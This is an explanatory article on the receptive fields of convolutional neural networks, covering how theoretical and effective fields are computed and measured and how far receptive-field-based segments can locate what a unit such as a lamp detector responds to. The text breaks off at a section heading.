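# Locating what a CNN unit detects: how far receptive-field-based segments can be trusted

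## What is a unit's receptive field, and what does it guarantee?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model, used mostly on images, whose layers apply small learned filters at every position of their input. The receptive field of a filter's output is the part of the image on which that output can depend. Computer vision took the term from neuroscience, where it has been common since Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on the cat's visual cortex. Engineers designing a network use receptive fields to make sure that a layer can take in a whole object. Researchers studying a finished network use them to trace a filter's output back to pixels in the image, and so to find out what the filter detects.

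Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a CNN trained on 2.4 million photographs to sort scenes into 205 categories. It was trained without object labels, yet in one of its late layers they counted six filters that respond to lamps, each to a particular type. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, single out filter number 13 of that network as a detector of table lamps. As evidence, readers see a row of photographs, each with a highlighted patch. But in that late layer, a filter's output for one photograph is a grid of 6 × 6 numbers, while the photograph has 227 × 227 pixels, so the grid alone doesn't show which of those 51,529 pixels support the claim.

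### Filters, maps and cells

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A filter, or kernel, is a small block of learned weights. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) gives the example of a 5 × 5 filter, which on a colour image has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights plus one constant. The network lays the filter on a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, then shifts the filter and repeats. This operation is called convolution. The network usually then sets negative totals to zero, a step called ReLU.

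A filter uses the same weights at every position, so if it responds to a vertical edge in one corner of the image, it responds to the same edge anywhere else. A filter, taken over all positions, is a *unit* (also called a *channel*). The grid of values that a unit produces for one image is its *activation map*, and one position in that grid is a *cell*. Saying that unit 13 detects lamps describes the filter, whereas saying that there is a lamp at a particular place describes one cell.

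The *stride* is how far the filter moves at each step. With a stride of 4, the filter skips three out of four positions in each direction, so the activation map is about a quarter as wide as the input. *Padding* is a border of zeros that lets the filter overlap the edge of the image. *Pooling* layers also slide a window, but the window has no learned weights. In the network with the lamp units, it keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 patch of a map. For an input n cells wide, a window of width k, a stride s and padding p on each side, the output is (n + 2p − k)/s + 1 cells wide, rounded down.

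From the second layer on, a filter reads activation maps instead of pixels. It takes in a small patch of cells across the maps of many units at once, and each of those cells has already read a patch of the layer below. So the region of the image behind a cell grows from layer to layer. (In a fully connected network, where every unit reads everything in the layer below, there is nothing to calculate: each unit depends on the entire input.)

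### Three regions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a cell of a lamp unit has a high value on a photograph of a bedroom. "The pixels behind this cell" can mean any of three regions.

The cell's *theoretical receptive field* is the set of pixels that *can* influence it. The architecture alone determines this region, through the layers' kernel sizes, strides and paddings, so it is the same for every unit in a layer and for every photograph, and training does not change it.

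Which pixels actually influence the cell also depends on the learned weights and the photograph. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, on average, these pixels lie mostly near the centre of the theoretical field. They named the region with a non-negligible influence the *effective receptive field*.

The *segment* is the patch in the published figure. A researcher makes it by enlarging the activation map to the size of the photograph and keeping the part that exceeds a threshold. This procedure uses the values and positions of the map's cells but does not measure any individual pixel's influence on the unit.

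These regions need not coincide. In the bedroom example, the theoretical field may include the lamp, the bedside table and most of the bed. The pixels that actually influence the unit may lie on the bright shade, or on the edge of the table under it. The segment may be a blob somewhere around the shade. The claim that the unit detects lamps is about the pixels with influence, but the figure shows the segment. Only the theoretical field can be calculated exactly by hand.

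### Size, spacing and position

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the answer for one dimension at a time; for an image one applies it to width and height separately. Start from a single cell in the last layer and work backwards. Suppose that this cell depends on a run of r_l neighbouring cells in layer l. Each of those cells reads a window of k_l cells in the layer below, and the windows start s_l cells apart. The starting points span s_l·(r_l − 1) + 1 cells, and the last window extends k_l − 1 cells further. Together:

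r_{l−1} = s_l·r_l + (k_l − s_l)

The last cell depends on itself, so the recursion begins with 1. Unrolled down to the image, it gives the width of the field in pixels:

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · Π_{i<l} s_i

The product of the earlier layers' strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells in the layer that the window reads. A window of width k covers k − 1 cells beyond the first, and each adds that distance to the field's width. A stride early in the network therefore multiplies the contribution of every later layer, so networks that shrink their maps early have wide fields. Padding doesn't affect the field's size. Le and Borji compute the same sum from the image upwards and check it against the backward recursion. Both methods give 400 pixels for a network that estimates human poses.

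The field's position needs two more quantities. The effective stride S is the product of all the strides, and it equals the distance in input pixels between the field centres of neighbouring cells. The effective padding P = Σ_l p_l · Π_{i<l} s_i is the distance by which the field of the first cell sticks out beyond the edge of the image. If one counts cells and pixels from zero, the field of cell u runs from pixel −P + S·u to pixel −P + S·u + r − 1, and its centre is

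c(u) = −P + S·u + (r − 1)/2

When researchers enlarge an activation map carefully, they place each value at the centre of its unit's receptive field. If every layer has an odd kernel size k and a padding of (k − 1)/2, these centres fall on pixels 0, S, 2S and so on.

A receptive field can have holes. When a stride exceeds the kernel width, the windows leave gaps between them. Dilated convolution also leaves gaps, because it spreads a kernel's weights apart by a factor α; the formula still works with α(k − 1) + 1 in place of k. In these cases, r is the side of the smallest square around the field, and some pixels inside that square may have no connection to the cell.

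### AlexNet, layer by layer

The lamp units are in a network with the AlexNet architecture, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers. Its first layer has 11 × 11 filters with a stride of 4 and produces 55 × 55 maps, which fits an input of 227 × 227 pixels, since (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55. The other rows of the table follow from the same two formulas.

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Padding | Map | Pixels added | Field r |
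|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 55 × 55 | 10 × 1 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 27 × 27 | 2 × 4 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 27 × 27 | 4 × 8 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 13 × 13 | 2 × 8 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 × 13 | 2 × 16 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 × 13 | 2 × 16 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 × 13 | 2 × 16 | 163 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 × 6 | 2 × 16 | 195 |

Zhou and colleagues report the same theoretical sizes for the layers they studied: 19, 67, 99, 131 and 195 pixels. The ReLU steps between the layers don't enlarge the receptive field because they act on one position at a time.

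For pool5, the layer with the lamp units, the effective stride is 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 and the effective padding is 2·8 + 3·(1·16) = 64. The centres are at 33 + 32u, or pixels 33, 65, 97, 129, 161 and 193. The receptive field of the first cell in a row runs from −64 to 130, so it covers 64 pixels of padding and 131 real pixels. The field of the third cell runs from 0 to 194 and just fits inside the image. In two dimensions, a cell in the middle of the map can depend on 195² of the 227² pixels, or 74% of the photograph. A corner cell can depend on 33%, and the average over all 36 cells is 52%.

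When a pool5 cell of the lamp unit activates in the middle of the picture, about a quarter of the photograph lies outside the cell's receptive field and cannot have caused the activation. The other three quarters contain the lamp and nearly everything else in the room.

### Networks with more than one path

AlexNet is a plain sequence of layers, but most later designs are not. A residual network (ResNet) adds each block's input to its output, so information can also skip the block. An Inception network runs several convolutions of different widths side by side and stacks their maps. A cell in these networks has many paths down to the image, each with its own r, S and P, and its receptive field is the union of the regions those paths cover.

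The union is easy to describe when the network is *aligned*, which means that all paths to a cell have the same centre. By the formula for c(u), any two paths i and j need

S⁽ⁱ⁾ = S⁽ʲ⁾ and −P⁽ⁱ⁾ + (r⁽ⁱ⁾ − 1)/2 = −P⁽ʲ⁾ + (r⁽ʲ⁾ − 1)/2

at every layer. In an aligned network the smaller fields nest inside the largest, so the size of the field is simply that of the widest path. Araujo and colleagues show with a toy example what goes wrong otherwise. One branch has a 5-wide kernel with stride 2 and some padding, the other has two 3-wide kernels with stride 1 and no padding, and the network adds their outputs. Both branches have fields of five samples, but the fields drift apart as one moves along the map. The second output depends on six input samples and the third on five. In such a network "the size of the field" has no single value, and neither does its centre.

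In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) avoid the assumption of alignment. Their algorithm works through the network from the image upwards and records the exact blocks of pixels each cell depends on, merging blocks that overlap. They then compute the average share of the image that a cell depends on, which is 52.5% for the last pooling layer of VGG-16, a sequential network with 13 convolutional layers. The formula gives the same result. With r = 212, S = 32 and P = 90, the receptive fields of the seven cells along one edge of the map span 122, 154, 186, 212, 186, 154 and 122 pixels of the image's 224-pixel width. The average is 72.4% of the width, which squared gives 52.5% of the area.

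*Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) points out that considering only the widest path ignores the rest of the network, and also defines a minimum receptive field size, measured along the narrowest path. In ResNet-50, the narrowest path to the last layer follows the shortcuts past every block and passes through only the 7-wide first kernel (stride 2) and a 3-wide pooling window. Its receptive field is 1 + 6 + 2·2 = 11 pixels wide, against 483 for the widest path. A cell in that layer adds up contributions from fields of very different widths, which the maximum size alone doesn't show.

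### How the fields outgrew the image

Araujo and colleagues computed the three quantities for the last feature maps of well-known classifiers:

| Network | Field r | Effective stride S | Effective padding P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (v2) | 195 | 32 | 64 |
| VGG-16 | 212 | 32 | 90 |
| MobileNet (v1) | 315 | 32 | 126 |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 32 | 239 |
| Inception (v2) | 699 | 32 | 318 |
| ResNet-101 | 1,027 | 32 | 511 |
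| Inception (v3) | 1,311 | 32 | 618 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,507 | 32 | 751 |
| Inception (v4) | 2,071 | 32 | 998 |
| Inception-ResNet (v2) | 3,039 | 32 | 1,482 |

The spacing of the cells has stayed at 32 pixels while the fields have grown more than fifteenfold. ResNet-50, for example, turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a map of 7 × 7 cells. Along one edge, the field of the first cell runs from pixel −239 to pixel 243, and that of the last from −239 + 6·32 = −47 to pixel 435. The image occupies pixels 0 to 223, so the fields of these two cells and the five between them all cover it completely. Each of the 49 cells can therefore depend on all 50,176 pixels. Carmichael and colleagues don't list ResNet-50, but their exact algorithm gives 100% for the ResNets they do list, which have 18, 34 and 152 layers.

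As a rule of thumb, the field has to be about twice as wide as the image for every cell to cover the whole image, because a cell at one edge must reach the opposite edge. Glaszner and Zach (2025) apply this rule in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* to networks that reconstruct medical scans of 320 × 320 pixels. They note that all pixels can influence each other only if the field is wider than 640 pixels. Their smallest network has a field of 49 pixels.

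Such wide fields may be less useful for classification than the table suggests. According to *Size Matters* (2021), a layer cannot recognise features larger than its receptive field. A pool2 cell in AlexNet, with a field of 67 pixels, may respond to a small lampshade, but it cannot respond to the whole of a lamp 150 pixels tall. Once the field is larger than the image, this limit no longer matters, and *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) reports that further layers then stop helping. The experiment trained four VGG networks of different depths on images of 32 × 32 pixels and fitted simple classifiers to the output of each layer. The accuracy of those classifiers rose from layer to layer only until the field outgrew the image.

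However, Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, increases roughly with the logarithm of the receptive field size, even when the field is much wider than the photographs. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the networks differ. In the VGG networks, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, while most of the wide-field networks that Araujo and colleagues compared have several paths and differ in many other ways. Araujo and colleagues conjecture that a large receptive field is necessary for high accuracy, but state that it is not sufficient.

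### What exactly the field guarantees

When a network's weights are fixed, a cell has the same value for any two images that match at every pixel inside its theoretical receptive field, however much they differ elsewhere. Luo and colleagues state this for single pixels, saying that no pixel outside the field affects the unit. The guarantee follows from the network's wiring alone, so it holds for every image, including untested ones. It also means that if an edit to a photograph changes the cell's value, the edit must have changed at least one pixel inside the field.

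A pixel can influence a unit only if it lies inside the unit's receptive field, but a pixel inside the field may still have little or no influence. Training may have left the weights along every path from the pixel to the unit close to zero. A ReLU along the way may output zero for a particular image, and then small changes to its input don't change its output. A 3×3 max-pooling window passes on only the largest of its nine values, so pixels that feed only the other eight have no effect through that window unless one of those values becomes the largest.

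The guarantee also covers only what causes a cell's value, which can still correlate with things outside the cell's field. For example, a cell whose field contains only a pillow and a headboard can have a high value mainly in photographs with a bedside lamp, because bedrooms have lamps. The field of a cell near the border also contains padding, which is not part of the photograph but indicates that the border is near. Glaszner and Zach saw a possible effect of this when their networks generated knee scans from scratch. The network with the 49-pixel field failed to produce a coherent overall anatomy but placed the knee correctly, and they attribute the correct placement to the zeros at the boundary.

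The guarantee is more useful the more of the image it excludes. For a conv1 cell in AlexNet, with an 11-pixel field, it excludes 99.8% of the image, so we know almost exactly where the evidence lies without looking at an activation. In pool5 it excludes about half the image on average, and in the last layer of ResNet-50 it excludes nothing. A segment drawn from that last layer may still be in the right place, but the only way to support that is to measure how much each part of the image influences the unit.

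### Operations that make every field global

The formulas assume that each output of a layer depends on a limited neighbourhood of the layer's input. A few common operations break this assumption, and a single one anywhere below a cell extends the cell's receptive field to the whole image.

The squeeze-and-excitation block is the clearest case. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, introduced it precisely because a convolution cannot use any context outside its local field. The block first averages the activation map u_c of each unit c over all H × W positions:

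z_c = (1/(H·W)) · Σ_{i,j} u_c(i, j)

Then a small two-layer network computes one weight between 0 and 1 for each unit from all these averages, s = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · z)), where σ maps any number into that range. Finally, the block multiplies every cell in the map of unit c by s_c. Changing one pixel in a corner of the photograph changes some average, which changes the weights and potentially every cell in every map. *Affine Self Convolution* (2019) states that this "effectively enlarges the receptive field maximally". Within one block, however, all cells of a unit get the same multiplier, so distant pixels can scale the whole map but cannot shift its peak. The block adds only 0.26% more computation to ResNet-50, so you can't tell from a network's size or speed whether it contains one.

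Self-attention goes further by computing the new value of a cell as a weighted average over all positions. The weights depend on the content of the image, so a distant region can affect one cell but not its neighbour. The two attention-based networks that Carmichael and colleagues list have a mean receptive field of 100%.

The effect of normalisation on the receptive field depends on the variant. Batch normalisation rescales each unit by a mean and a variance. During training, the network computes these from all activations in a layer, which, as Araujo and colleagues note, makes the field the whole image. After training, they are fixed constants, so the formula still gives the correct field. Other variants, such as layer or instance normalisation, compute their statistics from each image even after training, so the field is always the whole image.

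### One term, several meanings

The literature uses "receptive field" and "unit" inconsistently. Le and Borji reserve "receptive field" for the patch that a filter reads in the layer directly below. They use "effective receptive field" for the theoretical field, the region of the original image that can possibly influence the cell. Luo and colleagues use the same term for the much smaller region with a non-negligible influence. The claim that "the effective receptive field covers the whole image" is therefore true of ResNet-50 in Le and Borji's sense but may well be false in Luo and colleagues' sense. Luo and colleagues also use "unit" to mean a single position, whereas the 256 units that Zhou and colleagues count in pool5 are whole filters.

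The term "receptive field" is most likely to mislead when it is used for the segment itself. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) enlarge a filter's activation maps, apply a threshold and call the result the filter's receptive field. In one of their examples, three filters in the twelfth convolutional layer of VGG-16 have "receptive fields" on different parts of a car's wheel. A reader who assumes the usual definition will wrongly conclude that the rest of the car could not have affected these filters. Even in the ordinary VGG-16, a cell in this layer has a theoretical receptive field 164 pixels wide, on an image 224 pixels wide. Li and colleagues use a modified version in which a module modelled on squeeze-and-excitation averages over the whole image and switches filters on or off accordingly, so every pixel can affect all three filters.

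## How much of the theoretical field does a unit use on average?

The theoretical field of a cell in the last layer of ResNet-50 covers the whole photograph, so it doesn't help locate the cell's evidence. But the pixels in a field are not equally well connected to the cell. In a plain stack of convolutions, a central pixel reaches the cell along many routes, because many overlapping windows in each layer pass its value on, while a pixel in the corner of the field has only one route. Luo and colleagues worked out that, in the simple networks they analysed, a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the field like a bell curve, and that this curve widens much more slowly than the theoretical field as the network gets deeper.

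### Influence as a gradient

Let x_{i,j} be the value of the input pixel at position (i, j), and y the value of the central cell of an activation map. Luo and colleagues measure the pixel's influence by the partial derivative ∂y/∂x_{i,j}, the rate at which y changes when only that pixel changes. If the derivative is 0.2, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the cell by about 0.002. The effective receptive field consists of the pixels whose derivative is not negligible.

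One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every pixel. Back-propagation, the standard procedure for training, starts from a loss l, a number that measures the network's error, and applies the chain rule:

∂l/∂x_{i,j} = Σ_{i',j'} (∂l/∂y_{i',j'}) · (∂y_{i',j'}/∂x_{i,j})

To compute the effective field, researchers set ∂l/∂y directly, without computing a loss, to 1 for the central cell and 0 for all others. Only the central cell's term in the sum is then nonzero, so backpropagation gives the derivatives of that cell with respect to the input. In most networks these derivatives depend on the image, so researchers average them over many inputs.

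### From one cell to a bell curve

Take a network of n convolutional layers with one unit each, k × k kernels, a stride of 1, no ReLU and every weight equal to 1. In the backward pass, each layer copies a cell's gradient to every position in its window and adds up the copies where windows overlap. This is again a convolution with the kernel. A square of ones is the product of a row of ones and a column of ones, so it is enough to follow a single row. For k = 3:

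| Layers passed | Gradient along the row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 |

Each number counts the paths between a pixel and the cell. In two dimensions, the number of paths is the row's number times the column's, so after three layers the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. After 20 layers, the outermost number in the row is still 1 and the middle one is 377,379,369.

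For k = 2, the rows are the binomial coefficients of Pascal's triangle, and their shape approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve) as n grows. For larger kernels, they are the coefficients of (1 + z + … + z^{k−1})ⁿ, which also approach a Gaussian.

To find the width of the curve, divide each number by the total, kⁿ. The row then lists probabilities. A path consists of n steps, and each step picks one of the k positions in a window with equal chance, so a pixel's share of the paths is the probability that n random steps end there. One such step has a variance of (k² − 1)/12. Variances of independent steps add up, which gives a standard deviation of

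σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

For 3 × 3 kernels this is √(2n/3), while the theoretical width is 2n + 1. A stretch of four standard deviations, two on each side of the centre, holds about 95% of a Gaussian:

| Layers | Theoretical width | σ | 4σ | 4σ as share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 1.83 | 7.3 | 66% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.65 | 14.6 | 36% |
| 80 | 161 | 7.30 | 29.2 | 18% |

Quadrupling the network's depth doubles the width of the curve but nearly quadruples the width of the theoretical field, so the fraction of that width the unit uses roughly halves. With 80 layers, a square with sides of 4σ covers only 3% of the theoretical field's area.

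### What the derivation assumes

Real kernels don't have equal weights. If every layer uses the same positive weights w(m), scaled to sum to 1, the argument still works, but each step picks position m with probability w(m). Even the best choice of weights doesn't widen the curve much. For k = 3, the widest curve comes from putting half the weight at each end of the window, which gives a σ of √n, only 22% larger than with equal weights. Luo and colleagues tried a milder version, initializing a classifier with larger weights towards the edge of each kernel. In a few cases this made training 30% faster, but the benefit was not always significant.

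Uneven weights can also move the curve. Its mean is n · Σ m·w(m), so weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ shift it by a quarter of a pixel per layer, or five pixels after 20 layers. A unit's influence can therefore be centred on a different spot from its theoretical field, even in this simple network.

Weights of both signs are harder, because paths can cancel. Luo and colleagues leave the general case open and treat random weights instead, drawn independently with a mean of zero, as in a network before training. The average gradient is then zero everywhere, but its variance follows the same recursion as before, apart from a constant factor, and so takes the same Gaussian shape. (The typical size of a gradient is the square root of its variance, which makes that curve wider by a factor of √2. At 20 layers, 4σ is then about 50% of the theoretical width instead of 36%.)

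The proof also assumes a linear network. ReLU multiplies the gradient at each position by 1 if the activation there is positive and by 0 otherwise. If activations are symmetric around zero, and the pattern of ones and zeros is independent of the weights and of the gradients from the layers above, ReLU only rescales the variance. These are strong assumptions, and training presumably breaks the independence. Even if all the conditions hold, the proof only establishes convergence in distribution, meaning that the total influence over a stretch of pixels approaches the area under the curve, but single pixels may still deviate from the curve.

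Luo and colleagues checked the theory on artificial networks with 3 × 3 kernels and random inputs. The measured fields were Gaussian without ReLU and slightly less so with it, partly because the central cell often outputs exactly zero, which makes the gradient zero for every pixel. When they plotted the field's width against the number of layers, n, on logarithmic axes, the fitted slope was 0.56. This is slightly above the predicted 0.5, which corresponds to growth with √n, but far below the theoretical field's slope of close to 1. The field's share of the theoretical width fell with a slope of −0.43, compared with a predicted −0.5.

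### Stride, dilation and shortcuts

The random-walk argument extends to layers with strides. Where neighbouring positions in a layer's input lie D pixels apart in the image, each step is D times as long and its variance D² times as large:

σ² = Σ_l D_l² · (k_l² − 1)/12

For the pool5 layer of AlexNet, which contains the lamp units, this gives σ ≈ 30 pixels if we treat pooling as averaging. Four standard deviations are 118 pixels, or 61% of the theoretical 195. This share is high for an eight-layer stack because the last four layers, which have steps of 16 pixels, contribute most of the variance. The estimate assumes equal weights, so the trained lamp unit may well differ.

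Strides thus widen the effective field as well as the theoretical one. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured the effective field in ResNet-50 on the 5,000 everyday photographs in the COCO validation set. From one stage to the next, the effective field grew on average by almost the same factor as the stride.

Dilation has a similar effect, because it spreads the positions in a window apart. Luo and colleagues replaced three layers in a stack of 15 with dilated ones, using factors of 2, 4 and 8, and the effective field became much larger. With 3 × 3 kernels, the formula shows σ increasing from 3.2 to 8 pixels, while the theoretical width grows only from 31 to 53. But the measured field was rectangular, not round, probably because the layer with factor 8 supplies two thirds of the variance. A sum dominated by one step with three possible values is not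 close to a Gaussian.

Skip connections make effective fields smaller, according to Luo and colleagues. A path that skips a block passes through none of that block's kernels, so it doesn't spread there. If the skip connection and the block had equal weight, a typical path would go through only half of the blocks, and the variance would be half as large.

### Trained networks

These results are for networks with fixed or random weights. Luo and colleagues also trained two ResNets and measured the effective field before and after. The first had 17 residual blocks, no downsampling and a theoretical field of 74 pixels, and it classified the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. Its effective field grew considerably in training but still didn't fill the image, although its theoretical field was more than twice as wide. The second network had a theoretical field of 505 pixels and labelled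 each region of street scenes from the CamVid dataset. During training, its effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter to about 150, which is 30% of the theoretical field's width and 7% of its area.

So the architecture alone doesn't determine the effective field. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025), which uses CNNs to simulate how the structure of materials changes, states that training fits the field to the correlations in the data. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that the field grew during training in both of their networks, though two networks are too few to show how general the effect is.

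Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, measured nine ResNet variants trained on ImageNet. They fed in photographs of birds, averaged the gradients of the central cell in the last 7 × 7 map and fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian. The five standard ResNets came out as follows, with sizes in pixels:

| Network | Theoretical field | Fitted σ (x / y) | Quality of fit (R²) |
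|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 / 74 | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 / 97 | 0.785 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 / 62 | 0.945 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 / 61 | 0.937 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 / 59 | 0.930 |

The theoretical fields differ from those given for the same networks in the previous section because software libraries implement ResNets slightly differently. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the theoretical field more than triples, while the effective field stays the same or shrinks a little. Kim and colleagues point out that this contradicts growth with √n. The photographs are only 224 pixels wide, which limits what the fit can detect, but it gave 96 pixels for ResNet-34, so it can detect wider fields than it found for the deeper networks.

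Neither kind of field predicted accuracy. Wide-ResNet-50-2 has more units per layer than ResNet-50 but the same theoretical field of 427 pixels, and it was as accurate as ResNet-152. This is evidence against field size being the cause of the trend in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

For locating a unit's evidence, the width of the influence in pixels matters more than its share of the theoretical field. A σ of 60 pixels is small compared with a theoretical field of 971 pixels but large in a 224-pixel photograph. The influence is still at half its maximum 70 pixels from the centre, and the next cell's centre is only 32 pixels away, so neighbouring cells in the last layer of these networks draw on largely the same pixels.

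### Networks with very large kernels

The formula for σ implies that the effective field grows in proportion to the kernel width but only with the square root of the depth. A single 31 × 31 kernel with equal weights has a σ of 8.9 pixels. Fifteen 3 × 3 layers have the same theoretical width of 31 pixels but a σ of only 3.2, and reaching 8.9 would take 120 such layers.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, built a family of networks on this idea, called RepLKNet. To keep the cost down, each large kernel reads the map of a single unit, and 1 × 1 convolutions then combine the units. They compared two of these networks, with kernels up to 13 and up to 31 cells wide, to ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, using 50 ImageNet photographs enlarged to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. For each network they computed a contribution score for every pixel and looked for the smallest central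 area that holds a given share of the total score:

| Network | Area with 20% of the score | Area with 50% | Area with 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.9% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.1% | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| RepLKNet-13 | 11.2% | 30.2% | 96.3% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 16.3% | 43.2% | 98.6% |

If all pixels contributed equally, half of the score would come from half of the image. RepLKNet-31 comes close to that, but ResNet-101 gets half of its score from a square about 183 pixels wide. The two ResNets also help explain Kim and colleagues' result. With 51 more layers, the area containing 99% of the score grows by half, but the area containing 50% hardly changes, so the extra layers mostly add outer pixels that contribute little. Ding and colleagues suggest that a ResNet behaves like a collection of shallower networks because many of its paths skip layers.

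Ding and colleagues take the logarithm of the summed gradients before computing the areas, which narrows the gap between the strongest pixels and the rest and makes every field look wider. "99% of the score" therefore doesn't mean 99% of the gradient. The ranking of the four networks is so clear that the logarithm probably doesn't affect it. When the same team inspected trained 13 × 13 kernels in another network, the largest weights were in the centre, so the σ for equal weights is probably too high for trained kernels like these.

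Later networks used larger kernels. *WBMM* (2026) lists kernels of 51 × 51 in SLaK (2023) and 101 × 101 in PeLK (2024), but also notes that UniRepLKNet (2024) found 13 × 13 to be a strong size when the amount of computation is taken into account. *PeLK* (2024) repeats Ding and colleagues' measurement and shows high contributions spread over a much larger area. But accuracy did not keep rising with kernel size. On 224-pixel images, it was 81.6% with kernels up to 51 or 101 cells wide and 81.2% with kernels up to 151.

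In some of these networks, the effective field isn't bell-shaped. Wang and Xi (2025), in *UniConvNet*, plotted the fields of eight networks, each averaged over 1,000 images. In SLaK, some pixels away from the centre stand out, and in UniRepLKNet, pixels at quite different distances from the centre have a similar influence. Wang and Xi argue that a gradual decline from the centre matters more for accuracy than a large field. Much of their evidence compares plots of networks that differ in many other ways. In one closer comparison, their own network reached 82.7% accuracy with kernels of 7, 9 and 11, and 81.8% with kernels of 27, 29 and 31.

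A flat receptive field makes it harder to locate evidence, whatever its effect on accuracy. In a ResNet, the position of an active cell is a rough guide to where the evidence is, because pixels near the centre of the cell's receptive field have the most influence on average. In RepLKNet-31, position is a much weaker guide, even though the network has no attention or squeeze-and-excitation blocks.

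### Strong and weak neighbours

Even where a bell curve fits the field well, the field may not be smooth. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern in their measured fields, with pixels that have a strong influence right next to pixels that have a weak one. The pattern appeared in the fields of both the central cell and the network's final output. They call the weak pixels partially dead, and they call the measurement on the final output the dead pixel test.

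The pattern comes from kernels of odd width with a stride of 2. In one dimension, successive windows of width 3 cover positions 0 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 to 6. Positions 2 and 4 belong to two windows each, while positions 1, 3 and 5 belong to only one. In two dimensions, some positions belong to four windows, some to two and some to one, and the imbalance accumulates over the layers. A 1 × 1 kernel with a stride of 2, which ResNets use in some shortcuts, is the extreme case because it reads only one position in four.

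Kim and colleagues added a row and a column of zeros to each of these kernels. With an even width and a stride of 2, every position belongs to the same number of windows. The zeros did not change the network's output at first. After further training, which could adjust them, the checkerboard was gone. On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell slightly, from 95.3% to 94.1% for ResNet-101. But in a test where the network had to tell whether a randomly placed 8 × 8 patch was black or red, the modified ResNet-101 needed 10 rounds of training instead of 28 to reach 90% accuracy.

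The checkerboard affects any method that measures each pixel's importance by its gradient, because part of the pattern comes from the network's grid and would appear for any photograph.

### What an average gradient can miss

The size of an effective field depends on where one draws the line between negligible and non-negligible. In their theory, Luo and colleagues use one standard deviation as the field's radius, and *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* does the same. In their experiments, Luo and colleagues count every pixel whose gradient is above 4.55% of the central pixel's. For a two-dimensional Gaussian with the σ of ResNet-101, about 60 pixels, these choices give very different fields:

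| Radius | Gradient at the edge, relative to the centre | Share of the total inside | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 61% | 39% | 120 pixels |
| 2σ | 13.5% | 86.5% | 240 pixels |
| 2.5σ | 4.55% | 95.45% | 298 pixels |

The first circle covers less than a quarter of a 224-pixel photograph, and the last is wider than the photograph. So the width of an effective field means little unless the cutoff is stated. *UCAN* (2026), which presents an image-sharpening network, even uses the term to mean the theoretical field, as Le and Borji do.

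Another choice is how to handle the gradient's sign. Positive and negative gradients would partly cancel in an average, so Kim and colleagues and Ding and colleagues set the negative ones to zero first. This removes pixels that lower the cell's value when they get brighter. If a bright window suppresses a lamp unit, for example, the window's pixels would be missing from the unit's field even though they may decide whether it activates. Taking absolute values instead keeps these pixels. Training also matters, because Luo and colleagues' analysis of random weights relies on an average gradient of zero. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026), which studies networks that predict a whole function from a few sample points, notes that after training the average is generally not zero and also contributes to the measured field.

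Averaging over images also hides rare but strong influences. Kim and colleagues report that the gradients for a single image are sparse and differ between images, and that a clean bell shape appears only after averaging over many. A distant pixel that matters greatly in one image out of a hundred can have the same average as a pixel that always matters a little.

Finally, a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. Consider a unit that computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from a single pixel x. At x = 2, its value is 1 and the derivative is 0, so the pixel seems to have no influence. But setting the pixel to 0 lowers the unit's value to 0. ReLU and max-pooling create many such plateaus in real networks, so a weak average gradient doesn't prove that a pixel has no influence. Testing for larger effects requires larger changes, such as covering part of the image.

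Most of these measurements also describe a layer rather than a unit. Kim and colleagues average the central cell over all units in the last map before computing the gradient, and Ding and colleagues sum over them. If one unit's influence is centred left of the middle of its theoretical field and another's is centred right, the combined field can still look like a symmetrical, centred bell. The lamp unit's field may be narrower than that bell, or off to one side.

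## How is the field of one particular unit estimated from images?

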